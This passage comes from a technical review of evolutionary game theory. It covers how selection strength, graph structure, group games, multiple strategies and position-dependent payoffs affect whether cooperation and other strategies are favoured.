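Second-order results also depend on how payoffs translate into reproduction. McAvoy, Rao and Hauert (2021), in *Intriguing effects of selection intensity on the evolution of prosocial behaviors*, show that only the exponential form e^(δf) satisfies a short list of natural requirements, including that adding the same amount to every competitor's payoff should not affect who reproduces. With this form, the condition on the three-vertex line is a + b > c + d at every strength of selection, and the tie remains a tie.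 Both forms have the same first-order effects, so the choice between them doesn't matter under weak selection.

### When stronger selection changes the ranking

Wu, García and colleagues (2013), in *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games*, asked whether the most common strategy under weak selection remains the most common as selection grows. They studied well-mixed populations with rare mutation, in which individuals compare payoffs and imitate each other. For two strategies and two players, the ranking never changes. In the imitation process of *Strategy abundance in 2x2 games for arbitrary mutation rates*, this is because ρ_A/ρ_B equals e^(δS), where S is the sum of A's payoff advantages over all mixed populations. Increasing δ moves the ratio further from 1 but cannot change which side of 1 it is on.

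The neutral test lacks this protection. One example is a well-mixed population of four with this imitation process, where an A earns 3 against another A, a B earns 1 against another B, and an A and a B earn nothing against each other.

| δ | ρ_A | ρ_B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 0.1 | 0.257 | 0.211 |
| 0.5 | 0.266 | 0.098 |
| 1 | 0.245 | 0.033 |
| 3 | 0.106 | 0.0003 |

A always passes the relative test, but it fails the neutral test once δ exceeds about 0.91. A lone A earns less than the Bs around it, and strong selection usually removes it before it can benefit from meeting other As. McAvoy and colleagues point out that when selection is not weak, the neutral test splits into two questions: whether ρ_A exceeds its value at δ = 0, and whether slightly stronger selection would raise it further. In this example, when δ is between 0.41 and 0.91, ρ_A exceeds its value at δ = 0, but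 slightly stronger selection would not raise it further.

With three players per game, Wu and colleagues found that the ranking of two strategies can reverse as selection grows stronger. Whether the ranking reverses can depend on the exact function that turns payoff differences into imitation. With three strategies, rankings can change even in two-player games. This happened in about a quarter of games with randomly drawn payoffs, and more often as they added strategies. In some games, the ranking is the same in the limits of weak and strong selection but different at intermediate strengths.

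On graphs, reversals can occur with just two strategies. McAvoy and colleagues calculated exact fixation probabilities on a star of ten vertices under birth-death updating, for producers who pay a cost of 1 and divide a benefit of 5 among their neighbours. Under weak selection, producers fail both tests. Under intermediate selection they pass both, because chance can still put a producer at the hub with a few producers around it, and selection is then strong enough to spread the hub's offspring. When selection is very strong, this arrangement rarely arises, and producers' fixation probability falls below neutral again.

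The effect of strong selection also depends on where mutants arise. If each producer instead gives the full benefit to every neighbour, at a separate cost for each, producers on this star fail the relative test at every strength of selection under uniform initialization. Under temperature initialization they pass the relative test when selection is strong enough, though they still fail the neutral test. When selection is that strong, the hub of an all-producer population does almost all the reproducing, so non-producer mutants nearly always appear on leaves and rarely at the hub, where they would have the best chance of taking over.

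### Which test for which question

The neutral test suits a single invasion attempt, such as one mutant cell in a tissue or one new strain in an established colony. Its baseline should be the one for the place where the newcomer starts. The relative test is less suitable because it includes ρ_B, which describes the invasion of a population that does not yet exist by a reverse mutation that may never occur.

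The relative test is the one to use for long-run abundance, because a strategy that is hard to establish can still be common if it is even harder to replace. With the fixation probabilities of 0.009 and 0.008 used earlier for a population of 100, A mutants must appear about 111 times on average before one takes over, compared with 100 times for neutral mutants. B mutants must then appear about 125 times on average before one reverses the takeover.

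If mutation is biased, passing the relative test means only that selection raises A above its neutral share p. For example, if ρ_A = 0.012, ρ_B = 0.008 and one mutant in ten is an A, the population is all A about 14% of the time, which is more than the 10% expected without selection but far less than half.

When mutation is frequent, or when the game sustains coexistence, long-run abundance must be calculated from ⟨x⟩ at the actual mutation rate. On the path of four, stag is more common on average at u = 0.1, and hare is more common at u = 0.3. Comparing fixation probabilities would give stag in both cases.

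## What replaces a single coefficient in group games, with more strategies or with unequal positions?

The structure coefficient theorem covers games with two strategies in which players interact in pairs and every pair plays the same game. The relative test then depends on the payoffs only through a − d and b − c, so a single coefficient is enough to set their relative weight. If payoffs depend on several partners at once, on a third strategy or on the players' positions in the graph, the test involves more than these two differences.

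### One coefficient for each number of A partners

Suppose everyone has k neighbours and plays one game with all of them together. Let a_j be the payoff of an A player when j of its k partners are As, and b_j the payoff of a B player with the same partners. With one partner, a₁, a₀, b₁ and b₀ are the payoffs a, b, c and d of the two-player game.

The relabelling argument still works for the relative test. Swapping the names of the strategies exchanges a_j with b_(k−j), so these two payoffs must have equal and opposite weights. Peña, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary Games of Multiplayer Cooperation on Graphs*, write the result as

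Σ_j σ_j (a_j − b_(k−j)) > 0, with j running from 0 to k.

They call each difference a "gain from flipping", because it is the change in a B player's payoff when everyone in its group switches strategy at once. Only the ratios of the k + 1 coefficients matter, so there are k numbers to calculate. With one partner, the only ratio is σ = σ₁/σ₀.

In a well-mixed population where groups form at random, the coefficients are N for every j below k and N − k − 1 for j = k, so they are nearly equal when the population is large.

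For the cycle, where everyone has two neighbours, Peña and colleagues found exact coefficients, in the proportions 1, N − 2 and N − 3. A passes the relative test when

(a₀ − b₂) + (N − 2)(a₁ − b₁) + (N − 3)(a₂ − b₀) > 0.

On a large cycle this becomes

a₁ + a₂ > b₁ + b₀.

These four payoffs belong to the players next to a boundary. The As form an unbroken row. The last A in the row has one neighbour of each type and earns a₁, and the A behind it earns a₂. On the other side, the first B earns b₁ and the next one b₀. When the last A or the first B dies, its two neighbours, one of these As and one of these Bs, compete for the vacancy. The payoffs a₀ and b₂ go to players with no neighbour of their own type, which happens only when a single A or a single B is left.

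As in pairwise games on a long cycle, these contests are the same at almost every frequency of A, so the two tests agree for every three-player game.

### Linear public goods games

In a linear public goods game, each contributor pays γ. The group's contributions are multiplied by R and shared equally among all k + 1 members, whether or not they contributed. The payoffs are

a_j = Rγ(j + 1)/(k + 1) − γ and b_j = Rγj/(k + 1).

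A player who starts to contribute changes its own payoff by Rγ/(k + 1) − γ, however many partners contribute. The game is therefore additive, and the two tests agree.

Group games also have a more general condition for agreement: the tests must agree if a_j + b_(k−j) is the same for every j. Relabelling the strategies shows that the sum of the slopes of ρ_A and ρ_B depends only on these k + 1 sums. The weights on the sums add up to zero, because a game in which everyone earns the same causes no selection, so the two slopes add up to zero when all the sums are equal. With one partner, the condition is a + d = b + c. In the linear public goods game, every such sum is (R − 1)γ.

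On a large cycle, contributing passes both tests when R exceeds 1.5, whereas in a large well-mixed population with groups of three, R must exceed 3. For R between 1.5 and 3, a contributor on the cycle always earns less than a non-contributor would with the same partners, but selection still favours contributing. Peña and colleagues note that selection can never favour such a strategy in a well-mixed population.

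Many models instead let each individual join k + 1 groups, one centred on itself and one on each neighbour. A contribution then reaches people two steps away, so it matters whether an individual's neighbours are also neighbours of each other. The clustering coefficient C is the fraction of pairs of neighbours for which this is true. In their 2026 review, Wang and colleagues note that the exact threshold for R depends on C, while pair approximation leaves C out because it assumes a graph without triangles. For death-birth updating on a large graph that looks the same from every vertex, the coalescence times give the condition

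R > (k + 1)² / (k + 3 + (k − 1)C).

On a square lattice, where each individual has four neighbours and there are no triangles, R must exceed 3.57. On a triangular lattice, where k = 6 and C = 0.4, the threshold is 4.45. Without the triangles it would be 5.44.

Because the game is additive, pairwise coalescence times are enough, and the thresholds Wang and colleagues list for the neutral test also apply to the relative test.

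### Thresholds and synergy

According to *Ancestral social environments plus nonlinear benefits can explain cooperation in human societies*, most real public goods games are not linear. In the volunteer's dilemma, for instance, one contributor is enough to provide the whole benefit β to everyone in the group, and any further contributor pays γ for nothing. The payoffs are a_j = β − γ for every j, b₀ = 0, and b_j = β when j is at least 1. Putting these into the condition for the cycle gives

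β/γ > 2(N − 2)/(N − 3).

Counting the contests on the cycle with the neutral test's weights gives two more thresholds. A lone volunteer is more likely to take over than a neutral mutant when β/γ exceeds 2N(N − 2)/((N − 3)(N + 2)), and a lone free rider is when β/γ is below 2N/(N − 3). On a cycle of six, the thresholds are 2.67 for the relative test, 2 for the lone volunteer and 4 for the lone free rider. On a cycle of 100, they are 2.02, 1.98 and 2.06.

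A group may also need two or three contributors before anyone benefits. The table gives the thresholds for β/γ in groups of three. The middle three columns are for a large well-mixed population.

| Contributors needed | Lone cooperator beats neutral drift above | Cooperation beats defection above | Lone defector beats neutral drift below | Large cycle, both tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
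| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

In the well-mixed population, a contribution changes the outcome only if the group is exactly one contributor short. When a fraction p of the population contributes, the chance of this is (1 − p)² if the group needs one contributor, 2p(1 − p) if it needs two and p² if it needs three. The relative test averages this chance evenly over all values of p, which gives 1/3 in each case. The neutral test for a lone cooperator gives more weight to small p, where a contribution is often decisive if the group needs one contributor but almost never if it needs three. At β = 4γ, cooperation beats defection in all three games. Cooperation and defection both beat neutral drift if one contributor is enough, and neither does if the group needs all three.

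The two tests agree on the game that needs two contributors, even though it is not additive, because it meets the more general condition. For every j, a_j + b_(2−j) equals β − γ. The benefit required is also unusually low on a large cycle, where any benefit greater than the cost is enough. This is because the last A in a row has one A neighbour, so its group has the two contributors it needs, while the first B's group has only one and fails.

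Peña and colleagues also let volunteers share the cost, so an A player with j A partners bears γ/(j + 1). For groups of three, the relative threshold falls to 5/6 on a large cycle and 11/6 in a large well-mixed population. On the cycle, volunteering can therefore win even if the benefit to each player is less than the cost to a lone volunteer.

### Graphs with more than two neighbours

For larger k, Peña and colleagues estimated the coefficients by pair approximation. With three neighbours, σ₀ to σ₃ are in the ratio 7:31:61:45. The volunteer's dilemma then has a relative threshold of 144/45 = 3.2, compared with 4 in a large well-mixed population.

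These coefficients put more weight on groups with many cooperators than the well-mixed ones do. This helps cooperation in what *Ordering structured populations in multiplayer cooperation games* calls "cooperation games", a broad class in which every player prefers its partners to cooperate and everyone does better if all cooperate than if all defect. The gain from flipping rises with j in these games, so moving weight to larger j can only help cooperators. Peña and colleagues checked the estimated coefficients for every k from 3 to 100 and found that whenever cooperation wins a cooperation game in a large well-mixed population, it also wins on the graph.

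Their simulations supported the estimates on random regular graphs, but not on lattices or on rings where each individual has four or more neighbours. These graphs contain many short loops, which pair approximation does not account for, and the true thresholds were higher than the estimates. With six or more neighbours, the volunteer's dilemma without cost sharing was harder for cooperators on these graphs than in a well-mixed population. The advantage that graphs generally give cooperators over well-mixed populations therefore does not extend to heavily clustered graphs.

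### Effects that belong to a whole group

In *Nonlinear social evolution and the emergence of collective action*, Allen, Khwaja and colleagues (2024) found a condition for interactions of any form among any number of individuals. They write each individual's fitness as a sum of effects, one for each set S of individuals. An effect is present only when everyone in S is an A. In a pairwise game, the interaction term Δ is an effect for a set of two. If a group needs three contributors to produce a benefit, that benefit is an effect for a set of three.

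Let c(S, g) be the effect of S on individual g. Selection favours A when

Σ c(S, g) × r(S, g) > 0,

where the sum runs over all sets and all individuals. The "collective relatedness" r(S, g) measures how much more likely g is than an average individual to be an A when everyone in S is. The condition has the form of an inclusive fitness calculation, but with sets of individuals as the actors.

Under weak selection, r(S, g) depends only on the lengths of family trees. The relatedness is positive if the tree joining S and g to their common ancestor has a shorter total branch length than it would with an average individual in place of g.

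The condition is for the relative test, so comparing ρ_A with 1/N still requires a separate calculation. The condition holds at any strength of selection, but calculating the relatedness is practical only when selection is weak.

The main example is a "collective action dilemma". The m members of a set split a total cost γ equally, and a target receives β only if all of them contribute. Each contributor pays even if the others do not. In a large well-mixed population, selection favours helping a member of the set when β exceeds mγ, even if some of the members can produce part of the benefit, because partial benefits cancel out of the relative test. The same cancellation is why every row of the table for groups of three has a 3.

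Suppose the set is a row of four or more neighbours on a large cycle. Selection favours helping the individual at either end of the row if β exceeds 2γ, and helping either neighbour of that individual if β exceeds 4γ. It never favours helping anyone deeper inside the row, because when a target there receives the benefit, its competitors are also As, so the help does not spread the strategy.

Selection can favour much more costly help when the recipient is well connected. A windmill network consists of many small groups, or blades, joined at one hub. With h blades, selection favours a blade that helps the hub if hβ exceeds 7γ, because the hub's offspring can spread into every blade. With 70 blades, the benefit β need only exceed a tenth of the cost γ. Selection also favours a blade that harms an individual in another blade if the harm exceeds 14γ.

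Allen, Khwaja and colleagues also generated 50 networks by scattering 16 points in a square and linking neighbouring points. They treated each local cluster as a set that could act together. For 86% of targets inside a cluster, help evolved more easily on the network than in a well-mixed population. Help could evolve on the network for only 17% of targets outside the cluster, nearly all of them next to it.

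A population has exponentially many subsets, but a model needs only those whose members act together. If the two strategies differ by a small amount ε, the effect of a set of m individuals is of order ε^m. This extends the earlier argument that additivity is a good approximation for traits that evolve in small steps.

Another way to handle nonlinear effects is to keep a single benefit and a single cost but define them by linear regression on the number of offspring each individual had. This method always gives the right direction of change, but Allen (2025), in *Evolutionary Biology*, objects that it does so because it starts from data in which the change is already known. If help works best at an intermediate level, for example, the slope of a straight line explains little about why the behaviour evolved. Allen describes a framework by Matthijs van Veelen that adds nonlinear terms to the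 regression. It describes such an interaction better but does not predict the outcome of selection either.

### More than two strategies

With n strategies, selection favours strategy i if its average frequency in the long run is above 1/n. Tarnita, Wage and Nowak (2011), in *Multiple strategies in structured populations*, proved that two coefficients are enough for any n. Let a_ij be what strategy i earns against strategy j. Selection favours i when

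(σ₁a_ii + ā_i* − ā_*i − σ₁ā_**) + σ₂(ā_i* − ā) > 0.

Here ā_i* is i's average payoff against the n strategies, ā_*i is their average payoff against i, ā_** is the average payoff of a strategy against itself, and ā is the average of all n² payoffs. The first bracket averages the two-strategy comparison between i and each of the other strategies. The second compares i's payoff with the population average when all strategies are equally common. When n = 2, the inequality reduces to the original theorem, with σ = (2σ₁ + σ₂)/(2 + σ₂).

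Wage's *Evolutionary Games on Structured Populations under Weak Selection* gives an earlier version with three coefficients, one of which sets only the overall scale. The proof assumes that splitting every strategy into the same number of identical copies changes nothing. This assumption links games with different numbers of strategies, but it fails if a mutant must always differ from its parent, because after the split a mutant could switch to a copy of its parent's strategy, which was impossible before.

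As mutation becomes rare, σ₂ goes to zero and σ₁ becomes the ordinary σ, because the population seldom contains more than two strategies at once. Tarnita, Wage and Nowak apply the theorem to repeated donation games among players who always cooperate, always defect or play tit-for-tat. If games last T rounds on average and payoffs are averages per round, selection opposes constant defection when

(β + γ)(1 + 1/T) < 2σ(β − γ).

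Suppose β = 2 and γ = 1. In a large well-mixed population, σ = 1 and the condition fails however long the games last. On a large graph where everyone has four neighbours, σ = 5/3 and the condition holds if games last more than nine rounds. Without repetition, σ would have to exceed 3, so in this example neither repetition nor population structure is enough on its own.

When mutation is common, the second bracket matters too. In a large well-mixed population, σ₁ = 1 and σ₂ = Nu. With very long games and β = 2.75γ, the first bracket for constant defection is 0.083γ and the second is −0.056γ. Constant defection is therefore more common than average when Nu is below 1.5 and less common above that.

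Calculating σ₁ and σ₂ is harder than calculating σ. The effect of selection again depends on trios of individuals, but with three strategies the matching probabilities of pairs no longer determine those of trios, as they do with two. For example, if three individuals choose independently and at random among three strategies, each pair matches with probability 1/3 and all three match with probability 1/9. If instead all three match with probability 1/3 and all three differ otherwise, each pair still matches with probability 1/3.

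McAvoy and Wakeley therefore solve for the matching probability of every trio, which takes on the order of N³ equations, compared with N² for two strategies. But in additive games, pairs are enough for any number of strategies.

*Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs* (2024) provides a framework for group games with many strategies on graphs where everyone has the same number of neighbours.

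### When payoffs depend on position

Even with two strategies and pairwise meetings, one coefficient fails if the payoffs depend on where the players are. Let a(i, j), b(i, j), c(i, j) and d(i, j) be the payoffs to the individual at vertex i from a game with the individual at j. McAvoy and Wakeley show that the average frequency of A is

⟨x⟩ = 1/2 + (δ/2) Σ [K₁(i, j)(a(i, j) − d(i, j)) + K₂(i, j)(b(i, j) − c(i, j))] + terms of order δ²,

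where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of vertices. There are now two coefficients for each pair. The number of coefficients grows with the square of the population, but calculating them still requires only the probabilities that pairs of individuals match.

Their main example contrasts two kinds of good. A producer may make a separate good for each neighbour, as in grooming, and pay γ each time to provide β. Every pair then plays the same donation game, and a single σ is enough. A producer may instead make one good, such as a meal, pay γ once and divide the benefit β among its neighbours. If i has w_i neighbours, the payoffs for the divided good are

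a(i, j) = β/w_j − γ/w_i, b(i, j) = −γ/w_i, c(i, j) = β/w_j and d(i, j) = 0.

These depend on the positions of both players unless everyone has the same number of neighbours.

On the path of four vertices, with death-birth updating, payoffs summed over neighbours and rare mutation, the coalescence times found earlier give a critical β/γ of 4 for separate goods and 8/3 for a divided good. The two inner individuals have two neighbours each, so their payoff falls by 2γ when they make separate goods but only by γ when they make one good and divide it. Both thresholds hold for the neutral test as well as the relative one, because the payoffs are still additive and a mutant is equally likely to appear at any vertex.

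On graphs with highly connected hubs, this saving can be large enough for selection to favour producers of a divided good even when its benefit is less than its cost, as in the network of 50 individuals described earlier. Which type of producer selection favours more can also depend on the mutation rate. On a random graph of 50 individuals with β = 5 and γ = 1, McAvoy and Wakeley found that selection favoured producers of separate goods more strongly when mutation was rare, but producers of divided goods more strongly at slightly higher mutation rates.

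Su, Zhou and Wang (2018), in *Evolutionary multiplayer games on graphs with edge diversity*, studied groups in which some neighbours do the same job as the player and others do a different one, as when army ants carry prey together. If g₁ neighbours do the same job and g₂ do the other, the relative test needs a coefficient for each combination of the numbers of cooperators in the two jobs, or (g₁ + 1)(g₂ + 1) in all. For large random regular graphs, they estimated each coefficient by multiplying the ordinary coefficient for the total number of cooperating partners by the probability that this many partners, chosen at random, would be split between the two jobs in that way.

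In one of their games, a player benefits only if its group contains a cooperator in each job. When only one neighbour does the same job as the player, cooperation evolves much more easily under this division of labour than in a game where any two cooperators are enough. When 39 neighbours do the same job as the player, it evolves much less easily than in that game.
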